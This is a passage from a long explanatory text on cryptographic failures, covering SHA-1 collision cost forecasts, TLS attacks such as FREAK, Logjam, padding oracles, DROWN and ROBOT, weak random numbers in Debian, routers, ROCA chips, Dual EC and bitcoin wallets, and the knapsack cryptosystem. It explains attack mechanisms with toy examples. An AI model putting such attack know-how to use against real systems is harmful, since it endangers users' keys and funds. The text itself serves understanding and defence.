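
| Year | Walker's forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000 to $120,000, estimated by Stevens and two colleagues |
| 2017 | About $280,000 | $110,000 for the main phase, at the lowest rental prices |
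| 2020 | About $70,000 | $11,000, estimated by Leurent and Peyrin |

If we allow for the luck in 2017, the main phase would have cost about $275,000 on average, almost exactly what Walker's rule gives. This is partly a coincidence, because errors in his estimate offset each other. He allowed about 16,000 processor cycles for each SHA-1 operation, which made the estimate too high, as a reader pointed out that a recent Intel chip needed about 300. Another reader objected that the servers Amazon rented at the price Walker used were much weaker than the ones he had described, which made the estimate too low. The real attack also took about eight times as many operations as the 2^60 he had assumed.

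By 2020 his forecast was about six times too high. Walker had warned that graphics cards and better attacks could lower the cost. In Threatpost's *Practical SHA-1 Collision Months, Not Years, Away*, Schneier explained that the forecast accounted for cheaper computing but not for advances in the attack, which nobody could predict. The 2015 estimate of roughly 70 to 110 years of graphics-card time was too low, since the 2017 attack would have taken about 250 years with average luck.

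### The reasons for waiting

Leurent and Peyrin say people were slow to abandon SHA-1 because it took more than a decade to compute a collision, plain collisions are hard to use against a real protocol, and replacing a hash function is expensive. MIT Technology Review's *Faster Computation Will Damage the Internet’s Integrity* (2012) reported Walker's forecast with the reassurance that there was "ample time" to change. As late as December 2016, someone in a discussion among CAs and browser makers wrote of removing SHA-1 "before it has actually shown true weakness." Abalea (2016), in *Posted on behalf of customer*, replied with the 2015 cost estimate, and the first SHA-1 collision appeared two months later.

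The argument that collisions were only academic was reasonable for MD5 in 1996 and weaker after 2004, and the forged CA certificate refuted it in 2008. It held for SHA-1 signatures until 2020. Gutmann (2020), in *Recent improvements on SHA-1 attacks*, objected that Leurent and Peyrin exaggerated when they wrote that SHA-1 signatures offered virtually no security, because an attacker still needed two months and tens of thousands of dollars. He was right about the time and money needed for a first forgery, but an attacker can reuse one PGP collision against many victims.

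The argument about preimages has held up better, since nobody has published a practical way to find a file that matches a given MD5 or SHA-1 hash. An old signature on a file that no attacker helped to write is therefore still hard to transfer to another file. Preimage resistance did not protect the CAs, however, because they signed files that strangers had prepared. Leurent and Peyrin consider HMAC-SHA-1 relatively safe, even now, as a way to detect changes to a message using a secret key. Attacks on the opening exchange of a secure connection also remain impractical for SHA-1, because the attacker would have to find a chosen-prefix collision before the connection times out, usually within seconds.

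### SHA-2 and SHA-3

SHA-2, a family of hash functions with longer outputs that NIST introduced in 2001, has a design related to those of MD5 and SHA-1. After the attacks on those two functions, NIST opened a public competition for a new one. In October 2012 it chose Keccak, which became SHA-3. Sotirov and colleagues had expected the winner to become the usual choice for the next decade. However, nobody has broken full SHA-2, and the team behind the 2017 collision recommended replacing SHA-1 with either SHA-3 or SHA-256, the common 256-bit version of SHA-2.

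SHA-256 has 64 steps. *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (2024) traces the best collision attacks on shortened versions, from 21 and 24 steps in 2008 to 27, 28 and then 31. An attacker who can choose the starting state can reach 39 steps. The paper cites evidence that SHA-2 resists collisions better than SHA-1 partly because of how it computes the later words from the message block. Preimages are harder to find than collisions. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) reaches only 20 steps, though a theoretical attack reaches 41.

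SHA-1 was much closer to failure at a similar stage than SHA-256 is. Researchers had found collisions for 64 of SHA-1's 80 steps by 2006 and for 75 by 2011, six years before the full collision. Extending an attack by a few steps can take far more computation. The 75-step attack on SHA-1 needed about 13,000 times as much as the 70-step attack. The best collision attack on SHA-256 is still 33 steps short of the full function.

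## Why has SSL/TLS been broken so many times?

Wi-Fi encryption covers only the radio link. A connection to a web address that begins with https uses another protocol, which protects data from the browser to the website's server. Netscape designed it in the 1990s as the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), and later versions are called Transport Layer Security (TLS). SSL 2.0 came out in 1995 and SSL 3.0 in 1996, followed by TLS 1.0 in 1999, 1.1 in 2006, 1.2 in 2008 and 1.3 in 2018.

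Researchers have found serious flaws in every step of an SSL/TLS connection. The connection begins with a handshake, in which the browser sends a random number and a list of the methods it supports, and the server picks a method. The two then agree on a secret key, and the server proves its identity with its certificate and private key. Each side also sends a keyed checksum of the whole handshake so that the other can detect tampering. After the handshake, they encrypt everything with the new key.

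### Weak keys left over from export rules

US rules in the 1990s restricted the export of strong cryptography. To comply, SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 included "export" methods with public keys of at most 512 bits. These methods were deliberately weak, like GSM's A5/2 cipher. Researchers first factored a 512-bit RSA key in 1999. The government relaxed the rules in 2000. TLS 1.1 dropped the export methods and browsers stopped requesting them, but many servers still accepted them in 2015.

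*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) describes the FREAK attack, in which an attacker who controls part of the network intercepts a browser's request for ordinary RSA and requests export RSA from the server instead. The server replies with a temporary 512-bit key, signed with its real private key. The browser should reject this message because it never requested a temporary key, but Safari, Chrome, Internet Explorer and others accepted it and used the weak key. The attacker factors that key, decrypts the secret the browser sends, and computes the session key. The checksums at the end of the handshake don't stop the attack, because the attacker can use the secret to forge them.

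Factoring a server's temporary key took hours, too long for a live connection, but many servers kept the same key until they were restarted. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers spent about $100 to crack a key used by the NSA's website.

Browser makers could stop FREAK by correcting their code. Logjam, published the same year, exploited a flaw in TLS itself. It attacks Diffie-Hellman, the other common way to agree on a key. Both sides use a public prime and a public base, say 23 and 5. The server picks a secret exponent, 4, and sends the remainder when 5⁴ is divided by 23, which is also 4. The browser picks 3 and sends the remainder of 5³, which is 10. The server then divides 10⁴ by 23, and the browser divides 4³ by 23. Both get the remainder 18, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees 4 and 10 but needs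 one of the exponents to compute the secret, and nobody can feasibly find one if the prime is large enough.

In Logjam, the attacker replaces the browser's request for ordinary Diffie-Hellman with a request for the export version. The server signs a message containing a 512-bit prime, but the signature doesn't cover which version is in use. The attacker forwards the message as if it belonged to ordinary Diffie-Hellman, and browsers at the time accepted a prime that short.

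### One precomputation, many connections

The attacker still has to find an exponent, but most of that work depends only on the prime. Suppose the prime is 23, the base is 5, and the attacker has already built a table showing that 2 has exponent 2 and 5 has exponent 1. The browser's value of 10 is 2 × 5, so its exponent is 2 + 1 = 3. The server's value of 4 is 2 × 2, so its exponent is 2 + 2 = 4. The attacker can reuse the table against anyone else who uses that prime and base. For a 512-bit prime, the attacker builds a much larger table and then breaks each intercepted value down into numbers in the table.

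In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) built such tables in a week per prime, using 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores for part of that time. Breaking each connection then took about 70 seconds. Among popular sites that accepted export Diffie-Hellman, 82 percent used a prime that came with the Apache web server and another 10 percent used one other prime, so two tables covered 92 percent of these sites. An attacker can't reuse work this way against RSA, because each key has its own number to factor.

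Browsers don't normally wait 70 seconds, but the researchers could keep Firefox waiting indefinitely by sending it harmless warning messages. Some servers also reused their exponent, in Microsoft's case for two hours.

Adrian and colleagues then asked who could do the same to the 1024-bit primes in general use. They estimated that hardware costing about $13 million could prepare a table for one such prime per year, and that one table would let an eavesdropper passively read connections to 18 percent of popular https sites. Their estimates could be off by a factor of ten. They also argued that leaked NSA documents about decrypting private networks were consistent with such an attack, but acknowledged that the agency might have used another method.

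### A padding oracle, one byte at a time

Once the handshake is over, TLS encrypts the data, for many years often with a block cipher in a mode called CBC. The sender XORs each block of the message with the previous ciphertext block and then encrypts the result. To reverse this, the receiver decrypts a block and XORs it with the previous ciphertext block. The sender fills up the last block with one byte of value 1, two bytes of value 2, and so on. (TLS numbers its padding slightly differently.)

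Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* showed in 2002 how to read such a message when the server acts as a padding oracle. The attacker puts a made-up block in front of an intercepted one, sends both to the server, and tries different values for the last byte of the made-up block. When the server accepts the padding, the decrypted text most likely ends in 1. Here is an example:

| Value | Last byte |
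|---|---|
| Made-up byte that the server accepts | 01101101 |
| XORed with 00000001, the padding | 01101100 |
| Byte in the real previous ciphertext block | 00101111 |
| The last two values XORed: the message byte | 01000011, the letter C |

The attacker needs 128 tries on average to find the last byte, half of the 256 possible values. Sometimes the server accepts because the text happens to end in 2, 2, but the attacker can check for this by changing the second-to-last byte and trying again. To find the next byte, the attacker sets the last one so that it decrypts to 2 and varies the second-to-last until the server accepts 2, 2. A whole eight-byte block takes about 8 × 128 = 1,024 queries, compared with 2^64 possible values for the block.

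Vaudenay thought the attack was not very practical against TLS, because a server ended the connection after a padding error and the next connection had a new key. AlFardan and Paterson, in *Lucky Thirteen*, recount how other researchers soon got around this. A program that automatically reconnects and logs in sends the same password in the same place each time, so the attacker can make one guess per connection. OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, also revealed whether the padding was correct, because it skipped the checksum when the padding was wrong and so replied faster.

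The underlying mistake was that TLS computed a keyed checksum of the message before adding the padding, then encrypted everything, so the receiver had to examine the padding before it could verify anything. Vaudenay recommended padding the message before computing the checksum. Black and Urtubia (2002), in *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes*, argued for authenticated encryption, which combines secrecy with a check for tampering. TLS 1.1 and 1.2 kept the old order for CBC and instead required implementations to send the same error message after nearly the same delay, whatever had gone wrong.

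### How the padding attack came back

A server that finds bad padding can't tell where the message ends. Under the TLS 1.1 and 1.2 standards, the server was supposed to assume there was no padding and verify the checksum anyway. The standards acknowledged that this left a small difference in timing, but it was believed to be too small to exploit.

In 2013, AlFardan and Paterson exploited a small timing difference in how TLS servers verify the checksum on decrypted data. The checksum uses a hash function such as SHA-1, which works on 64-byte blocks and needs at least nine bytes for its own padding, leaving 55 in the final block. For example, 64 bytes of decrypted data might include a 20-byte checksum. If the padding is bad, the server hashes the other 44 bytes and a 13-byte header, 57 bytes in all, which requires an extra block. If there are two bytes of correct padding, it hashes only 55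 bytes and replies slightly sooner.

The timing difference is so small that the basic attack needed about eight million (2^23) connections to recover one block. A malicious web page could reduce this number by making the victim's browser open the connections and controlling where a login cookie appears. The researchers estimated that each byte of the cookie would then take about 8,000 connections. They considered the attack fully practical against DTLS, an error-tolerant version of TLS for voice and games. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2013) called it only "borderline practical" against DTLS and more theoretical against ordinary TLS. Another team had independently noticed the same timing difference but dismissed it as too small to measure over a network.

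Paterson had earlier helped prove that this kind of encryption was secure, as long as decryption never revealed why it had failed. None of the software he and AlFardan examined fully met that condition.

In 2014 researchers at Google published POODLE, which revived the padding attack in a simpler form against SSL 3.0. SSL 3.0 specifies only the last byte of padding, so a server can't check the others. The attacker copies a block containing part of a cookie over a final block of padding. About once in 256 attempts, the last byte decrypts to the right length and the server accepts the block, which reveals one byte of the cookie. Few browsers needed SSL 3.0 by then, but many still tried it when a newer version failed to connect. An attacker could cause that failure by blocking messages.

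### Bleichenbacher's attack on the key exchange

In the older RSA handshake, the browser picks a secret, adds padding that starts with the bytes 0 and 2, encrypts the result with the server's public key, and sends it. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher discovered that servers returned a distinctive error when this padding was wrong.

The attack works because anyone can alter an RSA ciphertext so that it decrypts to the original number multiplied by a number they choose. Suppose the public key uses 899, which is 29 × 31, and the server accepts only numbers from 20 to 29. The attacker intercepts a valid ciphertext, so the secret number must be in that range. The attacker then multiplies the secret by 2, 3, 4 and so on, and the server first accepts at 44. Of the ten candidates, only 21 fits, because 21 × 44 = 924, which leaves 25 after division by 899. With real keys, each acceptance rules out only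 some of the candidates, and the attack originally took around a million queries.

TLS kept this kind of padding but added a countermeasure: when the padding is wrong, the server makes up a random secret and continues, so the handshake fails later in the usual way. *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) showed how an attacker can detect this countermeasure in SSL 2.0. An SSL 2.0 server immediately replies with something encrypted under the new key, and in export mode only 40 bits of that key are secret. The attacker sends the same ciphertext twice, finds the key for the first reply by brute force, and tests it on the second. The key fits both replies only if the padding was correct, because otherwise the server makes up a new key each time.

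An attacker can decrypt a modern TLS connection even if the victim's browser never uses SSL 2.0. The attacker records the browser's TLS connections, modifies the encrypted secrets, and sends them to any SSL 2.0 server that has the same RSA key, such as the company's mail server. With about 1,000 recorded connections and 40,000 queries, the researchers could decrypt one connection in under eight hours, for $440 in rented computing. A bug in older versions of OpenSSL reduced the time to less than a minute on one processor core.

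In 2017 Böck, Somorovsky and Young reported in *The ROBOT Attack* that Bleichenbacher's original attack, with small changes, still worked against many servers. When the padding was wrong, some servers no longer sent a different error message, but they dropped the connection, timed out or sent an error twice. The researchers demonstrated the attack by signing a message with Facebook's private key. Products from at least seven vendors were vulnerable. Cisco would not fix one of its products, which it had discontinued but still appeared to be using for its own website.

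### When the code is wrong

Heartbleed, disclosed in 2014, was a mistake in OpenSSL, not in the design of TLS. A feature called heartbeat lets one side check that the other is still there. It sends some text and the text's length, and the other side sends the text back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length matched the text. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to that byte in the server's memory, possibly including passwords or the server's private key. Programmers fixed the mistake by adding this check.

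Beurdouche and colleagues found a different kind of coding error by sending messages to eight TLS libraries in the wrong order. Six had serious flaws. The Java library let a server skip nearly the whole handshake, including the message that proves its identity. An attacker could impersonate PayPal by sending a copy of its certificate, which is public, and going straight to the final checksum. Java computed that checksum from an empty secret, so the attacker could compute it too. The TLS standards listed the correct order of messages for each handshake method but left programmers to work out how to combine the methods in one program, and many programs accepted sequences that belonged to no method.

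### Why the repairs didn't last

The table shows how many servers researchers found exposed because of old features. The scans covered different groups of servers, so the figures can't be compared directly. FREAK also required a faulty browser.

| Attack | Old feature | Servers exposed |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK, 2015 | Export RSA | Over 25% of https servers |
| Logjam, 2015 | Export Diffie-Hellman | 8.4% of https sites among the top million |
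| DROWN, 2016 | SSL 2.0 | 33% of https servers, or 22% of those with trusted certificates |
| ROBOT, 2017 | RSA encryption | 27 of the top 100 domains |

Administrators had kept SSL 2.0 enabled because they thought weak encryption was better than none, especially for email, according to Aviram and colleagues. That would have made sense if breaking SSL 2.0 harmed only the people using it, but DROWN showed that it also endangered everyone else who connected to a server with the same key. Only 17 percent of HTTPS servers accepted SSL 2.0 themselves, but about twice as many were vulnerable. In 1996 two cryptographers had predicted that their attacks on SSL 2.0 would become irrelevant once servers stopped accepting it, but six million servers still accepted it twenty years later.

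The padding repairs failed because they tried to hide the result of a check that an attacker could still trigger. After servers stopped sending different errors, researchers measured response times instead. Programmers then reduced the timing differences, but researchers measured them more precisely. Böck and colleagues call the instructions for Bleichenbacher countermeasures in TLS 1.2 incredibly complex, and weren't surprised that programmers got them wrong. New versions of the attack appeared in 2019 and 2023.

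A practical argument for patching was that a website could patch its server in a day, while a new protocol version helps only when browsers support it too. In January 2013, more than four years after TLS 1.2 came out, only 11.4 percent of 200,000 surveyed websites supported it, and most major browsers didn't. This argument justified temporary repairs but was much weaker for features that hardly anyone used. When Böck and colleagues recommended turning off RSA encryption completely, the internet company Cloudflare told them that only about 1 percent of its connections used RSA encryption.

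People also put off repairs because the attacks seemed impractical. Vaudenay's doubts about his own attack were reasonable in 2002, since he knew of no way around the lost connections. But the later standards described a smaller timing difference as safe even though one timing attack was already known to have worked.

### TLS 1.3

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TLS, removed RSA encryption from the handshake in version 1.3 and dropped CBC mode, RC4 and all remaining export methods. Diffie-Hellman users still share a few standard primes, but the shortest is 2,048 bits long. The server now signs the entire handshake up to that point, including the list of methods, so the substitution in Logjam would make the signature invalid.

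The designers also invited researchers to analyze drafts. In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues modeled the protocol mathematically and found that a proposed way for users to prove their identity would have let an attacker impersonate them. The designers fixed the flaw before releasing the final version. Most of this work on earlier versions came after millions of people were already using the protocol.

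The record since 2018 is much better. No publicly known attack on TLS 1.3 itself lets an outsider read ordinary web traffic. But in 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described Selfie, an attack on devices that identify each other with a shared key instead of certificates. If a device uses the same key both to make and to accept connections, an attacker can send the device's own messages back to it, as in the attack on WPA3, and make it connect to itself. The security proofs for TLS 1.3 had not covered this case. Few websites are at risk, because browsers normally rely on certificates.

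The proofs also cover little of the code that implements TLS, so a mistake like Heartbleed could still expose a server that uses TLS 1.3. They don't protect a server whose RSA key is used elsewhere, either. Tibor Jager and colleagues showed that an attacker could use Bleichenbacher's attack on an older server to forge the signature that a TLS 1.3 server needs to prove its identity. TLS 1.3 no longer uses RSA encryption, but a website that uses TLS 1.3 can still be at risk if an administrator leaves RSA encryption enabled on an old mail server with the same key.

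## How can bad random numbers defeat a strong cipher?

Almost every use of cryptography depends on choosing numbers that nobody else can guess, and the security proofs for TLS 1.3 assume that both sides can do this. If a device can generate only 2^32 different 128-bit keys, an attacker has to try at most 2^32 keys, however good the cipher is.

A computer that follows fixed instructions can't produce unpredictable numbers by itself. It collects unpredictability, which engineers call entropy, from outside events such as keystrokes or from electrical noise in a special circuit, and uses it to form a short starting value. A pseudorandom generator then turns that value into as many random-looking bits as the software needs. Anyone who can guess the starting value can compute all of those bits.

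### What tests of the output miss

Random numbers can pass statistical tests and still be predictable. These tests can check whether 0 and 1 are equally common, or whether some patterns turn up too often. If a generator encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with AES, always under a key of all zeros, its output would pass, but anyone could reproduce it.

*Breaking a Password Manager* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes how two researchers recovered the lost password of a cryptocurrency wallet. They exploited a flaw in the password manager RoboForm, which until 2015 computed its "random" passwords from the date and time on the user's computer. A year has about 32 million seconds, so someone who knew the year and the user's settings had only about 32 million passwords to try (about 25 bits), however long and complicated the password looked.

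Testers can also look for repeats, which by the birthday estimate become likely long before a generator has used all its starting values. MIFARE cards and WEP repeated their numbers so often that an eavesdropper could notice. But a bad generator can go unnoticed for years in a popular product, because the keys look normal, the software works, and few people compare keys from thousands of separate devices.

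### Debian's missing entropy

In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, was investigating warnings from an error-finding tool that the random number generator in OpenSSL, the library that later had the Heartbleed bug, was using memory that no program had filled. He traced them to two nearly identical lines and removed both. Removing one was safe, but the other supplied all of the generator's entropy. He had asked about the lines on OpenSSL's developer mailing list, where one developer favored removing them if it helped with debugging.

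After that, the only thing that varied was the process ID, a number Linux gives to each running program. It normally goes no higher than 32,768, so on a given kind of processor there were only about 32,000 possible keys of each type and size. An attacker could compute them all in advance and try each one on a server.

Weimer (2008) announced on 13 May, in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, that Luciano Bello had discovered the flaw. Only Debian and systems based on it had the altered code, so reviewing OpenSSL's own version would not have revealed it. If all process IDs were equally common, comparing similar keys from about 210 Debian machines would probably have turned up a matching pair.

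New software couldn't repair the old keys, and Ulen points out in *Predictable random number generator in openssl* that users could have copied them to computers that never ran Debian.

### Two keys with a common prime

An RSA public key contains a modulus, the product of two secret primes. Nobody has publicly factored a well-made 1,024-bit modulus, but two moduli that share a prime are easy to factor. Suppose they are 437 and 323. Euclid's ancient method for finding the greatest common divisor subtracts the smaller number from the larger as often as possible, then repeats this with what is left:

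- 437 − 323 = 114
- 323 − 2 × 114 = 95
- 114 − 95 = 19
- 95 − 5 × 19 = 0

The last number before 0 is 19, which divides both moduli. The other primes are 437 / 19 = 23 and 323 / 19 = 17, so the attacker has both private keys. With real keys, the same calculation takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second.

Two groups searched the internet for such keys in 2012. *Ron was wrong, Whit is right* (Lenstra, Hughes and colleagues, 2012) collected public keys from the web and found that two in every thousand RSA moduli offered no security. Panteltje (2012), in *Interesting paper*, quotes the study's finding that more than 12,500 of 4.7 million distinct 1,024-bit moduli shared a prime with another. There are more than 10^150 primes of the right length, so the shared primes can't have been chance.

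Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012), in *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, scanned the internet from 25 rented computers in less than a day. They found 29 million machines that appeared to accept https connections and 23 million that appeared to accept SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Comparing millions of moduli in pairs would take trillions of calculations, so they multiplied all the moduli together and checked whether each one shared a factor with the product of the rest. They obtained the private keys of about 0.5 percent of the https machines.

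Most of these machines were routers, firewalls and similar devices that create a key when someone first switches them on. Such a device has no keyboard and has received little network traffic, so it has hardly any entropy. Two routers of the same model can start in the same state and pick the same first prime. If one router's clock then ticks a moment earlier than the other's, they pick different second primes. If the clocks agree throughout, both routers get the same key.

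The Linux developers fixed a flaw that had left the system short of entropy at startup, but Hastings, Fried and Heninger found in *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices* that the problem persisted. *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era* gives their 2016 result as 313,000 factored keys out of 81 million, or 0.37 percent. Bitsight's *The Impact of Flawed Pseudorandom Number Generators in Network Devices* compared yearly samples of 10 million keys and found that the number sharing a prime fell from over 20,000 in 2015 to just over 1,200 in 2021. Most of the weak keys still online belonged to devices that earlier studies had reported, so manufacturers seem to have fixed their new products while many owners kept the old ones.

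### Signing twice with the same nonce

RSA isn't the only scheme at risk. The signature schemes DSA and ECDSA, its elliptic-curve version, need a new secret nonce for every signature. Call the nonce k, the private key d and the hash of the message h. The signer computes a number r from k and public constants, then finds the s that satisfies

s × k = h + r × d

Both sides have to leave the same remainder when divided by a public number n. The signature consists of r and s, so an attacker has one equation with two unknowns, k and d. If the signer uses k again for a message with hash h′, r stays the same, which anyone can see, and there is a second equation:

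s′ × k = h′ + r × d

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the private key, d, and leaves (s′ − s) × k = h′ − h. The attacker solves this for k, then puts k into either original equation to find d.

For example, let n be 17 and r be 7. One message has hash 4 and s = 13, and the other has hash 10 and s = 15. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2 × k = 6, so k is 3. The left side of the first equation is then 13 × 3 = 39, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 17. So 7 × d must leave a remainder of 5 − 4 = 1, and d is 5 because 7 × 5 = 35 leaves 1.

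Sony used ECDSA to ensure that the PlayStation 3 ran only approved software. ECDSA needs a new random number for each signature. In December 2010, four years after the console went on sale, a group called fail0verflow revealed that Sony had used the same number every time. Anyone with two signed files could compute Sony's private key and sign their own programs. Sony couldn't simply withdraw the key, because consoles it had already sold relied on it to recognize genuine software. The signatures were valid, so a test that checked whether consoles accepted them would not have found the flaw.

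An attacker who can guess k, the random number used to make a DSA signature, can compute the private key from that one signature. Debian therefore told users to stop trusting even well-made DSA keys if the keys had been used to sign anything on an affected machine.

Lenstra and colleagues concluded that RSA, which uses two secret primes, is significantly riskier than schemes with a single secret, such as ECDSA. *Survey is good. Thesis is strange*, a post on Dan Kaminsky's blog, praised their data but rejected this conclusion. The other scan supports the post by showing that poor random numbers can ruin either kind of scheme. Heninger and colleagues recovered DSA keys from 1.03 percent of SSH machines, because of bad nonces, and RSA keys from only 0.03 percent.

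Many programs now compute k by hashing the private key together with the message, so signing needs no random numbers. This can still go wrong, and in 2024 researchers found that PuTTY, a popular SSH program, had always set the first nine bits of k to 0 when signing with one particular curve. About 60 such signatures were enough to recover the private key.

### ROCA: a certified shortcut

In 2017 researchers led by a group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced a flaw, known as ROCA, in chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. The chips had a good source of random bits but used them badly.

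Software usually finds a prime by testing random odd numbers until one passes, which is slow on a smart card. Infineon's secret shortcut multiplied the first few dozen primes to get a number M, and tried only candidates that left the same remainder as a power of 65,537 when divided by M. None of those primes can divide such a candidate, so the search ended sooner. But the shortcut excluded most primes. If M is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, primes above 7 can leave 48 different remainders, but powers of 65,537 leave only 12 of them. In Infineon's shortest keys, M was the product of 39 primes, and each 256-bit prime had only about 99 bits of randomness.

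An attacker who guesses the remainder knows a lot about the prime. In 1996, Don Coppersmith, from IBM's DES team, published a method that finds the rest of a prime from about half of its bits. There were still too many remainders to try, so the researchers replaced M with a smaller product that had far fewer possible remainders but gave just enough information for Coppersmith's method. They estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit key would take at most 97 days on one processor core, and a 2,048-bit key up to 141 years. An attacker could split the longer computation among many rented machines for $20,000 to $40,000.

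Infineon's products had passed two respected certification schemes, Common Criteria and the American FIPS 140. The chips resisted tampering, their random bits were good and the numbers they produced were prime. The certifiers missed how the shortcut affected the choice of primes, and outsiders couldn't check it because Infineon kept the method secret. Every public key carried the pattern, so once people knew what to look for, they could identify a weak key almost instantly. The flaw affected security chips in laptops and several countries' identity cards. In November 2017 Estonia suspended the certificates on about 750,000 of its cards.

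### Dual EC and its missing exponent

Infineon's mistake seems to have been an accident. Dual EC, a random number generator designed by the NSA, became an American standard in 2006, and the agency's constants made a back door possible. The generator uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. We can show how it works with ordinary numbers, keeping only remainders after division by 23.

Let P be 10 and Q be 5, and take all remainders after division by 23. If the generator's secret state is 7, it outputs the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17, and its next state is the remainder of 10⁷, which is 14. If the numbers are large, an outsider who sees the output can't easily find the next state. But if the person who chose P and Q knows that 10 is the remainder of 5³, they can cube the output to get 17³ = 4,913, whose remainder is 14, the next state. They can then predict everything that follows.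 The real generator dropped 16 bits from each output, so the attacker would also have to try 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained this at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They pointed out that whoever had chosen the two points could know the secret relation between them, but they accused nobody. The generator was slow, so many cryptographers assumed that nobody would use it. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden later revived the suspicion, and in December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. The company denied knowingly weakening anything. Nobody has published the secret relation for the standard points.

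Juniper, an American manufacturer of network equipment, used Dual EC in its NetScreen firewalls with a Q of its own. It said this was safe because the firewalls passed the output through a second, trusted generator. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in its software. Outside researchers compared versions and saw that someone had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012. They also found that the second generator never ran, because both routines used the same counter and the first left it at the value at which the second stopped. Whoever chose the new Q could passively decrypt traffic between offices that relied on these firewalls. The intruder only had to change a constant because Juniper's software already contained everything else a back door needed.

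### Bitcoin wallets

Anyone who learns the private key of a bitcoin address can spend the money in it. A wallet normally derives its keys from one secret, called a seed, which the owner writes down as 12 or 24 words. An attacker can generate possible seeds offline, compute their addresses and look for them in the public record of all bitcoin payments, which tests each guess against every wallet at once.

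The largest known loss of this kind involved Lubian, a Chinese mining pool whose members shared the rewards for processing bitcoin payments. Brave New Coin's *US$14 billion in Bitcoin quietly stolen* reports that someone took 127,426 bitcoin from the pool on 28 and 29 December 2020 by exploiting weak private keys. The coins were then worth about $3.5 billion. According to DL News' *Arkham links $3.5bn Bitcoin theft to quiet exit of Chinese mining giant*, the theft went unnoticed for more than four years, until the analytics firm Arkham described it in August 2025. Two months later, US prosecutors announced that they held 127,271 bitcoin, apparently the same coins. They did not explain how they had obtained the keys.

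Lubian's keys apparently came from a generator with a 32-bit starting value. In 2023, a research team called Milk Sad found the same weakness in a free wallet program, which produced a seed beginning with the words "milk sad" when the clock was set to zero. ChainCatcher's *The private key of 15 billion dollars in Bitcoin was accidentally cracked* reports that wallets with such keys received more than 14,000 payments marked as Lubian's mining rewards.

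In July 2026 thieves began emptying wallets created with Coldcard, a device made by the Canadian company Coinkite to keep bitcoin keys offline. The Hacker News' *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Flaw Linked to $70 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) describes one round of thefts that emptied 1,196 addresses in 41 minutes. Coinzeitung's *Fünf Jahre schwacher Zufall* puts the total stolen at about 1,779 bitcoin from more than 8,600 addresses.

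Coldcard contains a hardware random number generator, but for more than five years its software didn't use it to create seeds. Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026) explains that programmers had set an option to 0 to turn off the programming language's simple generator. A safety check was meant to stop the build if that option was missing, but it didn't test whether the value was 0. Both generators had a function with the same name, so the software silently used the simple one. The simple generator's starting value came mainly from the chip's serial number and timers.

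The table shows how long it would take to try every possibility at a million a second.

| Source of the key | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Debian, one type and size | 2^15 | 0.03 seconds |
| Lubian | 2^32 | 72 minutes |
| Older Coldcards | About 2^40 | 13 days |
| Newer Coldcards | About 2^72 | 150 million years |
| A sound 12-word seed | 2^128 | 10^25 years |

Newer Coldcards add random bits from another chip, but Bitcoin Optech (2026) reports that only 32 bits of this entropy reach the generator. An attacker who already knew the serial number and the timing would have much less left to search than the figure for these devices implies. Owners who had added at least 50 private dice rolls were safe, because 50 rolls of a fair die contribute about 129 bits, or 2.6 bits each.

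BTC-ECHO's *Bitcoin Hack bei Coldcard* reports that the weak seeds passed statistical tests. Coldcard's source code was public throughout, and Coinkite's final report counts at least 15 reviews that missed the flaw. Coinzeitung adds that many did not examine the whole firmware. The reviewers confirmed that the firmware contained the code for the hardware generator, but did not confirm that the device called it when creating a seed. An AI-assisted review in May and June 2026 listed 85 possible vulnerabilities and also missed this one.

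Coinkite suspects that the thieves used AI to find the flaw, which is plausible but unproven. Several developers quickly reproduced the attack with AI models, according to Bitcoin Optech, but they already knew where to look. Coinkite's build process now fails unless the software is connected to the hardware generator. As with Debian's keys, updating the software doesn't repair an old seed, so owners have to create a new one and move their money.

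## How much protection do years of expert scrutiny give?

Designers of public-key schemes usually publish their full designs and invite attacks, often for years before anyone relies on them. Some schemes that survived this scrutiny later failed, while RSA, elliptic curves and AES have lasted for decades.

### A knapsack with a hidden order

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first public-key encryption schemes in 1978. It uses the knapsack problem, which is to find the numbers in a list that add up to a given total. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every list.

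Some lists are easy, though. In the list 2, 3, 7, 14, each number is larger than all the earlier ones combined. To make 23, we must take 14, because the others add up to only 12. That leaves 9, so we take 7 and then 2.

The user keeps this list private and publishes a disguised version. Multiplying each number by 12 and taking the remainder after division by 31 gives the public list 24, 5, 22, 13. To encrypt the bits 1011, a sender adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and gets 59. The user multiplies 59 by 13, which undoes the multiplication by 12, and divides by 31, leaving a remainder of 23. The first, third and fourth numbers on the private list add up to 23, so the user recovers 1011.

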